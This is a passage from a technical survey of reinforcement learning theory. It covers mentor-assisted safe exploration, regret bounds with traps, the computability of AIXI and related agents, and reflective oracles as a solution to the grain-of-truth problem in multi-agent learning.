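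The guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it compares the two policies from the history Mentee has produced. Suppose the mentor never pulls the lever, but Mentee's prior gives $\nu$ a weight of 0.6. Mentee pulls the lever as soon as it acts for itself, and afterwards both policies are worth 0, so the guarantee holds. Watching the mentor doesn't help, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it infers nothing about the environment from the mentor never pulling the lever. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly.

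The test of Mentee used a $10 \times 10$ grid with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and traps that gave $-30$ at every step forever. Each tile was a trap with probability 0.2, and the dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All agents used $\gamma = 0.99$, planned six steps ahead and simulated 1,200 futures per action.

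Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps, where a single step cancels the reward from about 40 steps at a dispenser. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Its deferral probability fell slowly, and a memory-saving step in the planning algorithm delayed its return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

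Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were, and the other agents had no help. The comparison also left out a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, so it does not show how much of Mentee's advantage came from the mentor and how much came from not exploring on its own.

### Delegating single actions

Regret, unlike asymptotic optimality, includes the loss from a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for Markov decision processes with traps. At any step, the agent can let an advisor choose the action. The bound requires that, in every state, the advisor avoid actions that reduce the best achievable long-run reward and choose a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

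The agent uses a variant of Thompson sampling. Each of its hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor would act in it, and the agent discards hypotheses whose posterior weight falls below a threshold. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the optimal policy for it, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

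Unlike Mentee, this agent learns from what the advisor avoids. Suppose $\mu$ and $\nu$ start with equal weight, and the advisor would never pull the lever in $\mu$ but would pull it 10% of the time in $\nu$. Whenever the agent draws $\nu$, it would pull the lever itself, but it delegates because the pull might be fatal. Each time the advisor leaves the lever alone, the odds of $\nu$ fall by a tenth. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent discards $\nu$ after 44 such delegations, without having pulled the lever.

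As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret in normalised value falls at least as fast as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows roughly like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The constants are large. For ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and repairable mistakes that each lose up to ten steps of reward, the regret bound falls below 1 only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 300 million, even before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The proof also requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the agent's parameters for a particular $\gamma$, so the result lacks the generality of the universal setting.

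### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

More recent work replaces the finite list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe for $T$ rounds. The agent never observes how risky an action was and learns only by asking a mentor. The paper assumes that if two situations are similar, the mentor's action in one is almost as safe in the other.

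In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. For example, with a million sections, far fewer questions and a hundred million rounds, half the guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of about one in four million, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all the rounds is about four in a million.

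The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The agent can then follow its current best guess of that policy and ask the mentor whenever the situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is about to take. As $T$ grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero.

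Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. They criticise asymptotic optimality for treating an agent as successful once it is in a trap, and classify Cohen's mentor-based guarantees the same way. Their regret compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so it includes all the reward lost to a trap. A mistake can affect all later states, so the regret can be up to $T+1$ times the total damage from mistakes. That total must therefore go to zero as $T$ grows, which the agent achieves by asking the mentor about smaller differences when $T$ is larger.

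If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and other factors. After a million steps, this is about 3% of $T$ for $n = 1$ but 53% for $n = 10$. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. The agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor, who may be far from optimal. Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum even with a poor advisor, as long as the advisor is safe and sometimes chooses the best action.

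### A safe default instead of a mentor

Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. That policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar.

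An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, because a very unfamiliar input may lead to an enormous loss. Caution also fails if all inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a policy earns either 1 every time or $-99$ every time over 100 rounds. The agent may lose 99 by trying it once or forgo 100 by never trying it. Liaw and Plaut's agent therefore acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops acting in parts of that region where it has evidence of harm. The region grows with the number of rounds. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the regret is sublinear, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

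This agent gives up any benefit from acting on inputs outside the trusted region. The model also has no traps in the earlier sense, because a disaster causes a single huge loss but does not affect the next input.

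## What the guarantees assume about the model class

Most of the guarantees so far require the true environment to be in the agent's model class and to have positive prior weight. Some agents must also model something else correctly. For example, Mentee must model its mentor's policy, and Kosoy's agent must model its advisor's behaviour. Instead of the true environment, Nguyen and colleagues' agent needs a suitable state representation on its list, and AIQI needs a correct predictor of its own future rewards.

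The merging theorem requires only that the mixture not rule out anything that can happen in the true environment. Suppose the class contains two bandits, and the true environment tosses a coin at the start to decide which one the agent will face. This environment is not in the class, but the mixture still learns to predict it. The proof for Thompson sampling, however, requires the true environment to be in the class.

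### The class of all computable environments

The class of all computable environments is hard to specify because, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains, no algorithm can determine which programs always produce another percept. AIXI's model class therefore has to include programs that may stop, so the probabilities they assign to the next percept can add up to less than 1.

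A more serious problem is that no computable agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. Lattimore and Hutter showed this for deterministic agents, and Cohen and colleagues showed it for randomised ones.

An environment that contains a second agent with such a guarantee is therefore uncomputable in general, so the class of all computable environments does not include it.

### How uncomputable the agents are

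A program for a limit-computable quantity prints guesses that converge to the right answer, and Leike compares it to an anytime algorithm. We can stop the program whenever we like and use its latest guess, but we can't know whether it has run long enough. For example, to find out whether a program ever halts, we can run it and guess "no" until it halts, then switch to "yes". This guess changes at most once, but we may never know that a "no" is final.

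Leike proves that AIXI is not computable for any universal Turing machine. If it were, there would be a computable environment $\mu$ that runs AIXI's program and gives reward 0 while the agent's actions match the program's, then reward 1 forever once the agent deviates. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate would approach 0. But the value of deviating is always at least the prior weight $w(\mu)$, so AIXI would eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

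Learning is a bigger obstacle than planning. An agent that already knows a computable environment can compute an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best by planning over an effective horizon, but an agent that must learn the environment relies on a mixture whose predictions a program can only approximate in the limit. Choosing the exactly best action is harder still, because a program may never determine whether two almost equally good actions are tied.

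| Agent | Exact version | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for a known computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| BayesExp | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program halts. The table gives upper limits on the difficulty. Leike says that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the theorem that establishes this is about the optimal agent for a specially constructed mixture. Leike proves that AIXI itself is uncomputable for every universal Turing machine. For some of these machines, even a policy within 1/9 of AIXI's value would solve the halting problem.

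Leike expects that BayesExp is not limit-computable either, but constructs a variant that is. At step $t$, the variant replaces the Bayes-optimal policy with one whose value is within $2^{-t}$ of optimal, and the information-seeking policy with one within $\varepsilon_t/2$ of the highest expected gain. These errors vanish over time, so under the same condition on the horizon the variant is still weakly asymptotically optimal, a guarantee that no computable agent can have.

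### The grain-of-truth problem

When several agents share an environment, each agent faces a combination of the game and the other agents. The theorems apply only if each agent's model class contains this combination. Kalai and Lehrer studied this condition in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the policies the other players follow. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the policies of agents that learn about that same class.

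Small policy classes that contain their own best replies are easy to find. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. Let the class contain the policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever prior a player has over these policies, its best reply is also in the class. Leike points out that this no longer holds if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action.

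Adding the missing best replies to the class may not help. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, a player who considers a new policy possible has new beliefs and so may have a new best reply. That reply may be missing from the other player's class, and adding it there can change the other player's best reply. Solving this requires a class that already contains every policy this process could add.

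### Reflective oracles

Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, building on ideas by Paul Christiano, developed reflective oracles, which make such a class possible. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program, given this input, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The programs can use random bits and can query the oracle themselves, even about their own output.

A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that call it without contradiction, because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold $p$ in the query. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes is wrong because the program then never outputs 1, and always answering no is wrong because it then always does. If the oracle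 answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

The oracle also handles programs that may never halt by assigning their missing probability to the possible outputs. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines a complete environment. Leike's class consists of all these environments, including every computable one.

Optimal policies for these environments need nothing more powerful than the same oracle. Suppose two actions have values 0.7 and 0.5. There is a program that outputs 1 with probability

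$$\frac{0.7 - 0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.6,$$

so the agent can query whether this probability exceeds 1/2 and take the first action if the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. The agent never has to find out whether there is a tie. The Bayesian mixture of the class also belongs to the class, so a program with the oracle can compute a Bayes-optimal policy for it.

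Leike proves that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. The program that constructs one starts with rough answers to a few questions. It then adds questions and makes the answers more precise, revising earlier answers whenever it can't extend them consistently. Each answer converges. With such an oracle, Thompson sampling over the class is limit-computable too.

### Thompson samplers in an unknown game

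In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy. Leike proves that if all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle's class, then in every computable game and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that they are in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium goes to 1. The players don't need to know the rules or even that other players exist, and they can have different discount functions.

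The proof applies the single-agent theorem to each player. A computable game, combined with other players who use Thompson sampling, is an environment in the class, so each player's expected gap to the optimal value goes to zero, as does the probability of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$. For Thompson sampling, the result depends on the proof of optimality in mean, which has a weak point concerning steps late in a block. But the result holds for any policies that are optimal in mean and computable with the oracle, so another agent could replace Thompson sampling.

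In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin at every step. The first player gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. Choosing at random guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, so Thompson samplers eventually have values of at least $1/2 - \varepsilon$ with high probability. If both players discount in the same way, their values sum to 1, so neither value can then exceed $1/2 + \varepsilon$.

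In other games, the equilibrium may be bad. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The players may also respond badly to situations that never arise during play, since they cannot learn about them.

Wyeth and colleagues correct and extend these results. They require a prior whose weights sum to exactly 1 and which a program with the oracle can compute to any desired accuracy. Leike also allowed simplicity priors whose weights can sum to less than 1, but sampling an environment from such a prior may never finish. All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

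### Why Bayes-optimal players can get stuck

A Bayes-optimal player whose prior contains a grain of truth may still never explore enough to find its best reply. Leike shows this with dogmatic priors in matching pennies. The first player repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so they earn 2/3 and 1/3 on average, respectively. Each has a prior that predicts reward 0 forever after any deviation, so neither deviates. But the first player could earn 1 at every step by always playing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

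This example works only because the players do not know the game. In matching pennies, nobody can carry out a threat of permanent punishment, because a player who chooses at random wins half the time. For known repeated games in which all players see each other's actions, Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayes-optimal players with a grain of truth eventually play almost as in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a large class of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Leike had written that the players must also know that the others are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues show that this is unnecessary.

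Earlier impossibility results suggested that no large class could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games in which nature adds a small random real number to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players do not randomise. In matching pennies, they therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Leike replies that the oracle's class is countable and does not allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that two actions are tied. The convergence theorem is therefore consistent with Foster and Young's result, but it does not cover their perturbed games.

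### Agents that predict themselves

AIQI faces a grain-of-truth problem even when it is the only agent, because the rewards it has to predict depend on its own predictions. Kim and Lee also solve this with a reflective oracle. Their model class contains every reward predictor that a program with access to the oracle can compute to any accuracy, and AIQI breaks ties at random. Thompson sampling and Inq don't need an oracle in their model class when each is the only agent in a computable environment.

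Self-AIXI has the same difficulty because it predicts its own actions. The original proof that it is optimal assumed that the agent's policy class contained its own policy, but gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and gives the agent hypotheses about entire universes, including its own behaviour. The agent's actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it prefers to cooperate. As an alternative to reflective oracles, the paper constructs a universal predictor that can model universes containing other agents that use the same predictor.

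These agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This does not rule out the failure of the players with dogmatic priors, because those players' policies were also best according to their own beliefs.

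### If the true environment is not in the class

A Thompson-sampling agent can stay below the optimal value forever if its model class doesn't contain the true environment. Suppose arm 0 of a bandit gives a reward with probability 0.5 and arm 1 with probability 0.6. The agent knows arm 0's probability but considers only 0.3 and 0.95 possible for arm 1. Each reward from arm 1 multiplies the odds of 0.95 against 0.3 by about 3.2, and each failure divides them by 14. With six rewards in ten pulls, the odds fall by a factor of about 38.

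The agent therefore becomes almost certain that the probability is 0.3 and pulls arm 0 nearly all the time. It loses 0.1 per step, although it would pull the correct arm if it believed the other hypothesis. A Bayes-optimal agent also ends up pulling arm 0.

Small errors matter less in compact classes, where the version of MERL that groups environments into balls needs only a representative close to the true environment. This approach does not extend to the class of all computable environments.

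Wyeth and Hutter note that a universal mixture can also be viewed as a practical way to combine predictions, which doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. They also consider interpreting the probability lost when programs stop as ignorance. The agent then has a set of distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. Advocates of imprecise probability use such sets when the truth may lie outside the class. Wyeth and Hutter's theorems cover whether optimal policies exist under this approach and how computable they are, but not how much reward the agent earns if all its hypotheses are false.
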